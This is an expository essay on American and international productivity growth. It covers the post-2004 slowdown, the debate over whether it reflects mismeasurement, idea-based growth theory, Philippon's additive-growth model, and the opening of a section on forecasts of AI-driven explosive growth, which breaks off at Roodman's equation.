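Europe largely missed the revival. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer reported in 2008 that output per hour in 15 European Union countries grew by 2.4 percent a year in 1973–95 but only 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. American growth on the same measure rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent. Europe had a smaller IT industry and invested less in IT, and its TFP grew more slowly in services such as retail and wholesale trade. European firms could buy the same computers, so access to the technology was not enough to raise productivity growth.

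### How forecasters recognised the turns

Forecasters took years to recognise either change. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts of trend productivity growth that officials and economists published at the time. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, forecast trend growth of 2.8 percent a year. It lowered this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, six years after the usual date for the start of the slowdown.

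The table shows forecasts made by the CEA, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters at the start of each year during the revival.

| Year of the forecast | CBO | CEA | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
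| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

In 1997, two years into the revival, all three forecasts were at their lowest. The economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent that year, the average of the previous 23 years. Gordon, despite his doubts about computers, raised his estimate from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.5 percent in 2003.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate about 11.5 percent of the way toward the latest growth rate. Under this rule, a permanent one-point rise in growth takes about six years to add half a point to the forecast. This caution was reasonable because growth in a single year often differed from the trend by as much as the trend had shifted.

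In July 1996, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that new technology had fundamentally changed the American economy, calling this one of those "rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events." Official forecasts at the time expected no change in productivity growth. Greenspan was right that it could rise, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) show in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* that the CBO first estimated underlying TFP growth for 1999 at 1.3 percent, but since 2021 has estimated it for that same year at 2.6 or 2.7 percent. In their model, estimates of the trend change mainly because later growth changes how earlier growth is interpreted, and only secondarily because statisticians revise the old figures.

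The "new economy" forecasts of 2000 and 2001 did well at first. Growth of about 2.5 percent a year through 2006 was close to what forecasters expected, and those who cut their forecasts after the 2001 recession did so too early. But the forecasts failed as predictions of a lasting change, because productivity growth slowed again after 2004. The Survey's most optimistic forecast in the table, 2.6 percent a year for the next decade, dates from the beginning of 2004.

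## 2005 to 2019: the second slowdown and the dispute over whether it was real

American output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019, according to the BLS. At that rate it doubles in 47 years, compared with 32 years at the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The slowdown was slightly larger than the one after 1973, and it followed only about a decade of fast growth.

The table below compares the four postwar eras. The figures for output per hour come from Syverson (2016), *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. The TFP figures come from Robert Gordon's comment published with Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* He adjusts them for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The two sources date the eras slightly differently.

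| Period | Output per hour, growth a year | Doubling time in years | TFP, growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–73 | 2.7% | 26 | 2.1% |
| 1973–95 | 1.5% | 47 | 0.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 | 2.0% |
| 2004–15 | 1.3% | 54 | 0.5% |

The date of the slowdown matters because the financial crisis would be the obvious cause if productivity growth had slowed only when the Great Recession began, at the end of 2007. Fernald (2012), in *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession*, tested for breaks in the growth of business output per hour since 1973 without fixing their dates in advance. The test found one break in the spring of 1997 and another in the last quarter of 2003. Growth was 1.5 percent a year before 1997, 3.6 percent between the breaks and 1.6 percent from the second break to mid-2012. The slowdown therefore began about four years before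 the recession. The evidence is weaker for TFP, which is so volatile that the same test found no significant slowdown.

TFP fell by 4 percent during the recession, the sharpest fall since the Second World War. Much of the drop was temporary, because firms kept workers and equipment they were not fully using. By 2012 firms were using both normally again, and productivity was back on the slow growth path of the mid-2000s. In a later version of the paper, Fernald (2014) also rules out the housing and finance bubbles as explanations. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily.

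The economist Brad DeLong disputes this dating in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does…* (2014). He points out that potential output (what the economy could produce at full employment) grew by 3.2 percent a year up to late 2007 and 1.45 percent afterward. But potential output depends on labour and capital as well as productivity. Productivity growth could have slowed around 2004, and the recession could then have slowed the growth of labour and capital.

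### Growth per person and population growth

GDP per person slowed even more than output per hour. R Street's *The new century brings remarkable downshift in per-capita GDP growth* puts American growth at 2.22 percent a year from 1950 to 2000 and 0.89 percent over the next 15 years. The doubling time rose from 32 years to 78. These dates exaggerate the change in the trend, because the later period starts near the top of a boom and includes the recession.

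After 1973, rising hours worked per person offset much of the productivity slowdown's effect on GDP per person, but they no longer did so after 2000. R Street lists an ageing population and a falling share of people in work among the possible reasons for slower growth.

Growth also slowed in other rich countries. For the years before 2000, the table uses the estimates given earlier from Jones (United States), Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (France), and Kejriwal and Lopez (Japan). The last column uses figures from R Street, including its ten-country comparison, *Growth in per-capita GDP*. Doubling times are in brackets.

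| Country | Postwar boom | After the boom | First 15 years of the century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2.5% (28 years) | 1.9% (36 years) | 0.9% (78 years) |
| France | 3.5% (20 years) | 1.9% (38 years) | about 0.5% (about 150 years) |
| Japan | 7.6% (9 years) | 2.8% (25 years) | about 0.7% (about 100 years) |

Italian GDP per person fell by 7 percent over those 15 years. Australia grew fastest of the ten large advanced economies in R Street's comparison, at 1.44 percent a year, so none of the ten reached 2 percent.

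Japan's GDP per person grew only slightly more slowly than America's, despite Japan's reputation for stagnation. The gap in total GDP growth was much larger because only America's population kept growing.

Fernald projected long-run American growth of 2.1 percent a year, which resembles the familiar 2 percent trend in GDP per person but refers to total GDP. If the population grew by 0.7 percent a year, for example, GDP per person would grow by only 1.4 percent and take 50 years to double. His projection was low partly because he used official forecasts of slow growth in hours worked. Slower population growth does not directly explain the slowdown that began around 2004, however, because that slowdown appears in output per hour.

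### Gordon and Cowen: the easy gains are gone

Gordon thinks that nothing since has matched the great inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. In his view, computers and the internet gave the economy a one-time boost between 1995 and 2004, as offices replaced typewriters, calculating machines and filing cabinets, but did not permanently raise its growth rate. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he added six "headwinds," including demography, education, inequality and debt. He expected them to cut long-run growth in GDP per person to half or less of the 1.9 percent a year achieved from 1860 to 2007. At half that rate, GDP per person would take 73 years to double.

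His TFP figures fit this account, since TFP grew at almost the same rate after 2004 as in 1973–95. Martin Baily, who also commented on Byrne and colleagues' paper, adds evidence from individual industries. The industries that sped up after 1995 were generally the ones that slowed after 2004, as expected if a single wave of improvement had passed through them. Baily notes that some of this pattern may be chance, because unusually fast growth in one decade tends to be followed by more ordinary growth in the next.

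But an economist looking at the same TFP series in 1995 would have had as much reason to be pessimistic, and TFP then grew almost four times as fast for nine years. The series is good evidence that the computer boom ended, but much weaker evidence that no other boom will follow. Baily himself expects future gains to come in surges.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a related argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He wrote that the United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, the inventions of 1880 to 1940, and the large gains from sending bright but uneducated children to school. A country can make most of these gains only once. Cowen dates the stagnation from 1973, when the growth of median income slowed sharply, so he sees the boom after 1995 as an interruption of it.

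Cowen also suspected that GDP overstated recent progress. Government services enter GDP at cost, and more spending on health care or schools counts as output even if patients and pupils do no better. The complaint that the statistics miss the benefits of new technology implies the opposite, that GDP understates progress. In a 2016 column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?*, he concluded that an undervalued technology sector could not explain much of the slowdown.

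### Summers: too little demand

Lawrence Summers blamed the slowdown on weak spending. In November 2013 he revived the term "secular stagnation," which the economist Alvin Hansen had introduced in 1938. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until the two match. Summers suggested that the short-term rate needed to match them, after inflation, might have fallen to minus 2 or 3 percent. Central banks cannot cut their rates far below zero, so spending could stay too low for years. One sign of weak spending was that American inflation had stayed low before 2007, even during a huge housing bubble.

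Weak demand can slow productivity growth because firms with too few customers buy less equipment, and this seems to have happened after 2010. In Byrne and colleagues' figures, capital per hour worked grew by 3.1 percent a year from 2004 to 2010, then shrank by 0.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2014. Growth in output per hour fell from 1.9 to 0.7 percent a year, while TFP growth hardly changed.

Weak investment explains less of the slowdown that began around 2004. Growth in output per hour fell by 1.8 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2004–14, and slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 1.3 points of that drop.

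Demand might also affect TFP, for example if firms reorganise more readily when sales are strong and workers are scarce. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a reply to Byrne and colleagues, points out that 1995–2004 was the only one of the past four decades with sustained high demand. It attributes 30 to 50 percent of that decade's rapid growth in potential output to demand. The estimate is a guess based on one coincidence, and causation could run the other way, since a promising new technology encourages firms to invest and hire.

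### Vollrath and the optimists

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argued in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slow growth is largely a result of success. As people get richer they have fewer children and live longer, so workers eventually make up a smaller share of the population. People also spend more of their income on services, where productivity tends to grow slowly.

Ageing lowers hours worked per person rather than output per hour, so it may well explain why GDP per person slowed more than productivity did.

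The shift to services is a weaker explanation for the sudden change around 2004. Byrne and colleagues estimate that services and other hard-to-measure industries gained about 10 percentage points of business output between 1987 and 2013, and that their TFP grew about 2 points a year more slowly than elsewhere. Multiplying the two gives a drag of 0.2 points a year by 2013. About half of the shift had happened by 1998, which leaves roughly 0.1 points for the later slowdown. When they recalculated TFP growth with every industry's share fixed at its 1987 level, the difference was even smaller. TFP growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries, so the slowdown came mainly from within industries.

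More optimistic economists thought digital technology would raise productivity later. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that digital progress had recently accelerated. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson 2018) lists delayed gains as one of four ways to reconcile exciting technology with weak productivity. The others are that the excitement is misplaced, that the statistics miss the gains, and that a few firms capture the gains while others waste effort fighting over them. Syverson had earlier pointed out that electrification raised productivity in several waves, so the boom of 1995–2004 need not be the only one from computers.

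But a delay of unknown length is consistent with almost any run of weak growth figures. The claim that the statistics missed the gains is easier to test, because it implies that a specific amount of output was produced but not counted.

### How GDP could miss the gains

GDP can miss some of the value of new technology in two ways. First, it values products at their market price, so it does not include consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. If a free map on a phone replaces a $20 atlas, the user may be better off even though recorded spending falls. Second, Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertisers, and national accountants treat advertising as an input for the firms that buy it, like a baker's flour, and not as final output.

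Statisticians can also get prices wrong. They calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a computer costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast, its price has in effect halved, and an index that misses the improvement will understate growth. For example, from 2010 the official price index for business computers moved almost exactly with their average selling price, which implies that computers had stopped improving, a conclusion Byrne and colleagues consider implausible.

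Measurement errors could explain the slowdown after 2005, like the one after 1973, only if they had grown enough to account for the measured fall in productivity growth.

### The size of the missing output

Syverson calculated how large the economy would have been in the third quarter of 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, with hours worked unchanged. Quarterly productivity growth in nonfarm business had fallen from 0.711 to 0.330 percent, a difference of 0.381 points. Over 43 quarters this compounds to:

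1.00381^43 = 1.178

Without the slowdown, output would have been 17.8 percent higher, or $3.2 trillion a year if that percentage applies to all of GDP. Productivity may have slowed less outside nonfarm business, so Syverson preferred a measure for the whole economy, which gives $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per American. To explain the whole slowdown, new products would have to give the average American that much each year in unrecorded benefits that did not exist in 2004. Byrne and colleagues estimate the lost output at $3 trillion for the business sector alone.

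Syverson compared this sum with published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet, updated to 2015. Most were below $150 billion. The largest used a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow that counts the value of the time people spend online as well as the money. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage, $21.90 an hour, and added disposable income, for a total of $128,400 per person. He put the internet's benefit at 3 percent of that, or about $3,850 per person with home broadband. After subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004, he got $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. This estimate is probably too high, since many people would not value every free hour at their full wage.

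Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 OECD countries between 1995–2004 and 2005–14, with the average falling from 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 percent. If digital output missing from the statistics were responsible, the measured slowdown should be larger in countries that use or produce more digital technology. Syverson found no significant relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the technology sector's share of the economy. Each comparison covered only about 25 countries, so he could have missed a weak relationship, but a dominant cause should have been visible.

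He then looked at the American industries most likely to produce the hidden output: computer manufacturing, information and computer services. Their real output, after subtracting inputs bought from other industries, grew by 64 percent from 2004 to 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion, that output would have had to grow to nearly five times its 2004 level. Accounting for even a third of it would have required growth of 170 percent.

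The last test compares GDP with the separate estimate based on incomes. If firms were paying people to make products and then giving those products away, incomes should exceed recorded spending. Incomes did exceed spending after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year, but the gap began in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

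### Correcting the figures

Byrne and colleagues instead tried to correct the errors both before and after 2004. They used better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, made rougher adjustments for software and specialised equipment, and counted more spending on intangible investments such as training and design. They also estimated the effects of better internet service, online shopping, imports and fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from shale. The table shows growth in business output per hour.

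| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published growth a year | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| Equipment, software and intangibles | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Internet, online shopping, imports and fracking | about −0.1 | about +0.1 | about −0.2 |
| Corrected growth a year | about 3.65% | about 1.7% | about 1.9 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods but make the slowdown slightly larger, because computer production moved abroad. Computers and communications equipment made in the United States fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014. If statisticians underestimate the quality of an imported computer, they understate investment and imports by the same amount, and the two errors cancel in GDP. So although the official indexes for these products had become less accurate, the errors had less effect on measured American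 output.

Byrne and colleagues left most of the value of free digital services out of this calculation. Watching online videos mainly takes the viewer's time, and they compare the benefit to that of playing football with one's children, which is valuable but not part of market output. They cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh that the gains are equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business growth a year. Valuing the services by the advertising that pays for them gives almost no gain, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

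### Replies from other economists

Gordon agreed that the slowdown was real but thought Byrne and colleagues were too dismissive of free services. He pointed out that Syverson's $842 billion is equivalent to about 0.6 points of growth a year, twice their figure and a third of the slowdown. But he added that GDP also left out large benefits from earlier inventions, including free television in the 1950s, running water, and a fall in infant mortality from 22 percent in 1890 to about 1 percent in 1950. If the $842 billion is added to recent growth, a fair comparison would add such gains to the earlier periods too, and growth might then have slowed by just as much.

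Baily had believed that measurement error explained a significant part of the slowdown, but wrote that the paper changed his mind. He still thought the statistics missed much of the improvement in hospital care. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had argued that official figures understate growth, said that services were the greater problem. They employ about 80 percent of private-sector workers, and he thought improvements in many of them would be hopelessly difficult to measure. Both objections are good reasons to doubt the level of measured growth, but they do less to explain the slowdown, because growth also slowed in manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, where measurement is relatively good.

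The corrections are uncertain because, by 2014, about 68 percent of investment in information technology went to software and specialised equipment, whose prices are especially hard to measure. Byrne and colleagues tested an extreme case in which software prices fell 5 percent a year faster than the official index after 2004 but not before. This assumption added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour.

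## Why growth stayed near 2 percent, and whether it is exponential at all

The slow growth after 2004 is more or less worrying depending on why growth had averaged 2 percent before then. Early models of research-driven growth imply a constant rate, so output per person would keep doubling every 35 years. In later models, new ideas get harder to find, so growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. Since 2022, a few economists have argued that productivity grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

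### Constant growth from constant research

Solow's model takes technological progress as given, so it cannot explain the growth rate. Around 1990, Paul Romer and others built endogenous growth models, in which technology comes from people who do research. Romer's central point was that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which has to be written only once, as Jones explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

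In these models, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If a million researchers produce 2 percent growth, they can keep doing so forever, and two million would produce 4 percent, which cuts the doubling time from 35 years to 18. This requires that when the stock of ideas doubles, the same number of researchers find twice as many new ideas each year.

Jones points out that economists designed all modern growth theories with steady growth in mind, so the models' ability to reproduce it is weak evidence for them. A better test is their prediction that more research leads to faster growth, which has failed. The 1995 paper with the forecast from 1929 challenged these models by noting that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown exponentially without a matching rise in economic growth. According to Jones (2002),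 the share of American workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75 percent. If growth had risen in proportion, a 2 percent rate would have become at least 6 percent, and output per person would have been doubling every 12 years by the 1990s.

Defenders of a constant rate can reply that a larger economy has more products to improve. If researchers are spread over more products, each product gets no more research than before, and growth need not rise. Testing this reply requires data on research into a single product.

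### The idea production function

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones modified Romer's model so that more research no longer means permanently faster growth. The central equation is an idea production function:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas and c is a constant. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some teams make the same discoveries. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Romer assumes that φ = 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but less than proportionally. If φ is 0, they make no difference, and if it is negative, they make new discoveries harder, perhaps because researchers found the easy ones first.

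Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = c × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

When φ is below 1, a growing stock of ideas pulls g down and growing research effort pushes it up. Growth is steady when the two effects cancel. If research effort grows at rate n, R^λ grows at λn, while the drag from the stock of ideas grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting them equal gives:

g = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and research effort growing by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas grows at a steady rate of 1 ÷ 3, or a third of a percent a year. If GDP per person rises in proportion to that stock, it doubles every 208 years. Sustaining 2 percent growth would require research effort to grow by 6 percent a year, doubling every 12 years.

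A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. With the same values, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas 26 percent above its previous path. Since the share of people doing research cannot rise forever, research effort can ultimately grow only as fast as the population. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. It applies to the countries that share ideas taken together, not to each one separately. Luxembourg, for example, benefits from research done everywhere, so its own population growth does not determine its growth rate.

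### How much harder ideas are to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For the American economy as a whole, this estimate has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been stable or falling.

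The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved roughly every ten years. This decline can't be explained by researchers being spread over more products, because they all worked on one kind of product. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms.

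The quantity 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, each doubling of a technology multiplies the research needed for the same percentage growth by 2^(1 − φ). For chips, 1 − φ is only about 0.2, so each doubling in density requires 15 percent more research. The total increase in research was large because density doubled some 20 times. For corn and soybeans, the value is 6 or 7, so each doubling requires roughly 64 to 128 times as much research. The estimate for the whole economy is about 3, which gives the value φ = −2 and implies that each doubling requires eight times as much research.

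Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment, accepted that ideas are harder to find in the sense that a given percentage gain takes more research, but asked why researchers should be expected to deliver a constant percentage. For the economy as a whole, measuring gains of fixed size instead does not remove the problem, because with φ at −2 those gains also take more research than they used to.

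### Temporary sources of growth

If steady growth is only a third of a percent, something else must have kept actual growth near 2 percent. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Jones and Fernald, 2014) attributes more than three-quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people who do research. In 1940, less than a quarter of American adults had finished high school and about 5 percent had four years of college. By 1993, over 80 percent had finished high school and over 20 percent had four years of college.

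In his 2022 paper, Jones adds a third source, the movement of workers and capital into uses that suit them better. He estimates that population growth, the only permanent source in the theory, accounts for about 20 percent of growth since 1950. Twenty percent of a 2 percent trend is 0.4 percent a year, which would double output per person every 174 years.

The other sources of growth are level effects spread over decades. For example, if each year of schooling makes a worker 5 percent more productive, productivity rises as long as each generation stays in school longer than the last. Once everyone gets 20 years of education, workers remain more productive, but education no longer adds to growth.

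The decline could be fairly quick. Suppose research effort has been growing by 6 percent a year, which sustains 2 percent growth in ideas when φ is −2, and growth in research effort then drops to 1 percent. By a formula in Jones's paper, growth in ideas would fall from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent in 15 years, which is halfway to its new steady rate.

This theory explains why more research did not bring faster growth, but it makes the steadiness of the 2 percent trend somewhat coincidental, because several temporary boosts had to overlap in a way that kept their total nearly constant for decades. The theory also does not give a date for the slowdown. Jones and Fernald think that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the number of researchers growing rapidly for another few decades, and research would no longer depend on population if AI could do it.

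### Growth by a fixed amount

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, proposed in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage. As he put it, "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth*, 2022).

A TFP index that starts at 100 and gains 1 point every year grows by 1 percent in the first year and doubles after 100 years. By then, a gain of 1 point is only half a percent, so reaching 400 takes another 200 years. The table compares this pattern with the other theories, each starting from growth of 1 percent a year.

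| Theory | First doubling | Second doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 70 years | 70 years |
| Ideas get harder to find (φ = −2), research effort grows 1% a year | about 120 years | about 190 years |
| Ideas get harder to find (φ = −2), research effort stays constant | about 230 years | about 1,870 years |
| Additive growth | 100 years | 200 years |

Philippon sets U.S. TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That gain was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent by 1987, when the index reached 2, and about 0.8 percent by 2026. On this view there was no productivity slowdown to explain, because a steady yearly gain becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises.

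Output per hour grows faster than TFP because firms invest part of the additional output in capital. Its yearly gains keep increasing, but its growth rate still falls. In a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) forecasts that GDP, with population held constant, will be 59 percent higher in 2060 than in 2020, whereas under the exponential model it would double.

The two models also differ in how much the timing of a productivity surge affects later GDP. Philippon considers what would have happened if the American surge of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. GDP would now be twice as large if growth is exponential, but about 15 percent larger if it is additive. He finds the smaller figure much more believable.

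### Testing the additive model

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Is Growth Additive?* (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of Stanford.) They used American TFP data from 1890 to 2022 and let the trend drift over time in both models. For each starting year, they used each model to forecast a range of values for TFP ten years later, then scored the model by how probable it had made the actual outcome. They began by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being the better one and updated that probability as the scores accumulated.

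The data were inconclusive up to about 1960. The probability of the additive model then rose, and it has been close to 1 since about 1980, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Data from 1909 to 1949, the years Solow studied in 1957, barely change the starting probabilities, so he had no strong reason to reject exponential growth.

The final probability probably overstates the evidence. A new ten-year forecast begins every year, so the forecasts overlap, and one long stretch of weak growth counts against the exponential model many times. The economists do reduce the weight of each score to a quarter, partly because they regard neither model as exactly true. They also acknowledge that they could not reject a path that curves upward, but less than an exponential one. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that TFP growth has slowed than that TFP follows a straight line.

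They next converted forecasts of output per hour by the Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters into forecasts of TFP. Both sets fit the additive model better, except for the council's optimistic forecasts of 2017 to 2021. This is weak evidence about whether TFP follows a straight line or an exponential curve, because when TFP grows by 1 percent a year, two such paths that start together differ by only half a percent after ten years. The forecasters may simply have expected slower growth.

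The additive model also forecast better in all but one of 23 countries between 1950 and 2022. It fits Taiwan and South Korea well, though the result for China is ambiguous. But most of these countries were catching up with the United States for much of the period, and catch-up growth slows under any theory, so the American result matters more. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, the main claim is the narrower one that American TFP growth is "conditionally additive."

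### Shrinking fluctuations

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Report likelihood ratios* that the additive model gets much of its advantage from how it treats yearly fluctuations. In that model, a typical fluctuation has a fixed size in points, so it shrinks as a percentage as TFP rises, whereas in the usual exponential model the percentage stays constant. American fluctuations have become smaller since the 1950s, which favours the additive model whether or not the trend is a straight line.

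Erdil compared how probable the American data since 1954 are under each model. They were about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the other. When he let the size of fluctuations change over time in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise someone's confidence in the additive model from 50 percent to only 61 percent.

Callum Jones and colleagues later allowed for breaks in volatility and still found a probability close to 1 for the additive model. In single-number forecasts, which ignore volatility, its average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. Philippon had earlier simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model outperformed the exponential one by as much as it did in the postwar data in only 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those that included a slowdown. Shrinking fluctuations therefore cannot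 explain all of the additive model's success, though Erdil's result suggests that the postwar data alone favour it only slightly.

### TFP, GDP and research effort

Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, objected that GDP in advanced economies had looked exponential until recently, even if TFP had not. He also doubted that TFP means much, because new technology often comes built into new equipment, and economists may then count it as investment. Philippon replied that the additive model also predicts output per hour better, which does not depend on how economists measure capital. To explain why GDP looked exponential, he suggested that rising education lifted growth in the 20th century. Charles Jones also identifies rising education as one of the temporary sources of growth.

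The two theories are more compatible than they look, because additive growth describes the path of TFP, while the idea production function is meant to explain it. Philippon reads his results as evidence that φ is about zero, but a φ of zero would give constant yearly gains only if research effort were constant, and measured research effort has risen more than twentyfold. TFP is now almost five times its 1930 level. With φ at −2, keeping the yearly gain constant while TFP rose that much would require about 23 times as much research, close to the increase Bloom and colleagues measured.

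Philippon accepts that additive growth does not explain why research productivity fell. He puts less trust in the research figures, because formal R&D is only part of innovation and the data rarely go back before the Second World War. Estimates of φ also depend on the method used. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys several methods, from simple calculations to Bayesian inference, each suited to different kinds of data.

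### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe several centuries of growth, so Philippon uses three breaks, each followed by larger yearly gains. The table uses his figures, with TFP in 1930 set to 100.

| Period | Points gained a year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
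| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

He links the last two breaks to general-purpose technologies, and the surge of the 1930s to electricity in particular. The 1650 break came too early for the Industrial Revolution to explain it, and he suggests that people may have been working longer hours.

Philippon's TFP figures for the years before 1930 are rough estimates based on British GDP per person, while his later figures are American TFP. The largest break therefore falls where one series replaces the other. The break is real, since a formal test on American data alone dates it to 1933, but the switch seems to exaggerate its size. Yearly gains rose about ninefold in the combined series, compared with about three and a half times in the American one.

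Erdil objects that a model with so many breaks can fit almost anything. He counts 11 adjustable numbers in Philippon's long-run model, against two in a simple exponential one. When he gave the exponential model the same number of breaks, it fit the British data better by a factor of 3,742, although he warns that a ratio this large may reflect an error in his calculation. Callum Jones and colleagues also gave the exponential model at least as many breaks as the additive one, and the additive model still did better. But they used American data since 1890, so both results can be right. Growth may be close to additive within an era and close to exponential across several.

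Philippon similarly suggests that each year there is at most a 1 percent chance that a new general-purpose technology will start a new era, with yearly gains that depend on the level of TFP at the time. His model cannot predict when the next era will begin or how large its gains will be, so even if TFP has followed a straight line since the 1930s, it could follow a steeper one in the future.

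## Forecasts of explosive growth, 2000 to 2026

Some forecasters expect a new era of explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and far exceeds any in Philippon's record. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in 2.6 years. The threshold applies to total world output, not GDP per person. The most recent doubling of world output took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

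The forecasts draw on two arguments. One extrapolates from thousands of years of history, over which growth has sped up. The other applies growth theory to a hypothetical economy in which machines can do all human work.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. In a 2000 revision, he fitted three modes to estimates of world output over the past two million years.

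| Mode | Doubling time | Year it began to dominate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The figure for industry applies only to the new part of the economy. Total world output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributed the gap to a long, gradual transition from the farming mode.

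In each growth mode, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump were similar in size, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought the transition could come within a century.

This estimate is less precise than it looks because it comes from only three earlier jumps, one of them the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Hanson's other model, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the same history almost as well and gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson puts the doubling time at days rather than weeks and says the data suggest it only "weakly."

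His preferred model also implies that world output should have grown by slightly over 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in about 13 years. Output actually took 19 years to double.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced the separate modes with a single smooth acceleration. David Roodman did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much AI might change the economy. The core of his model is one equation:

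growth rate of world output = s × Y^B

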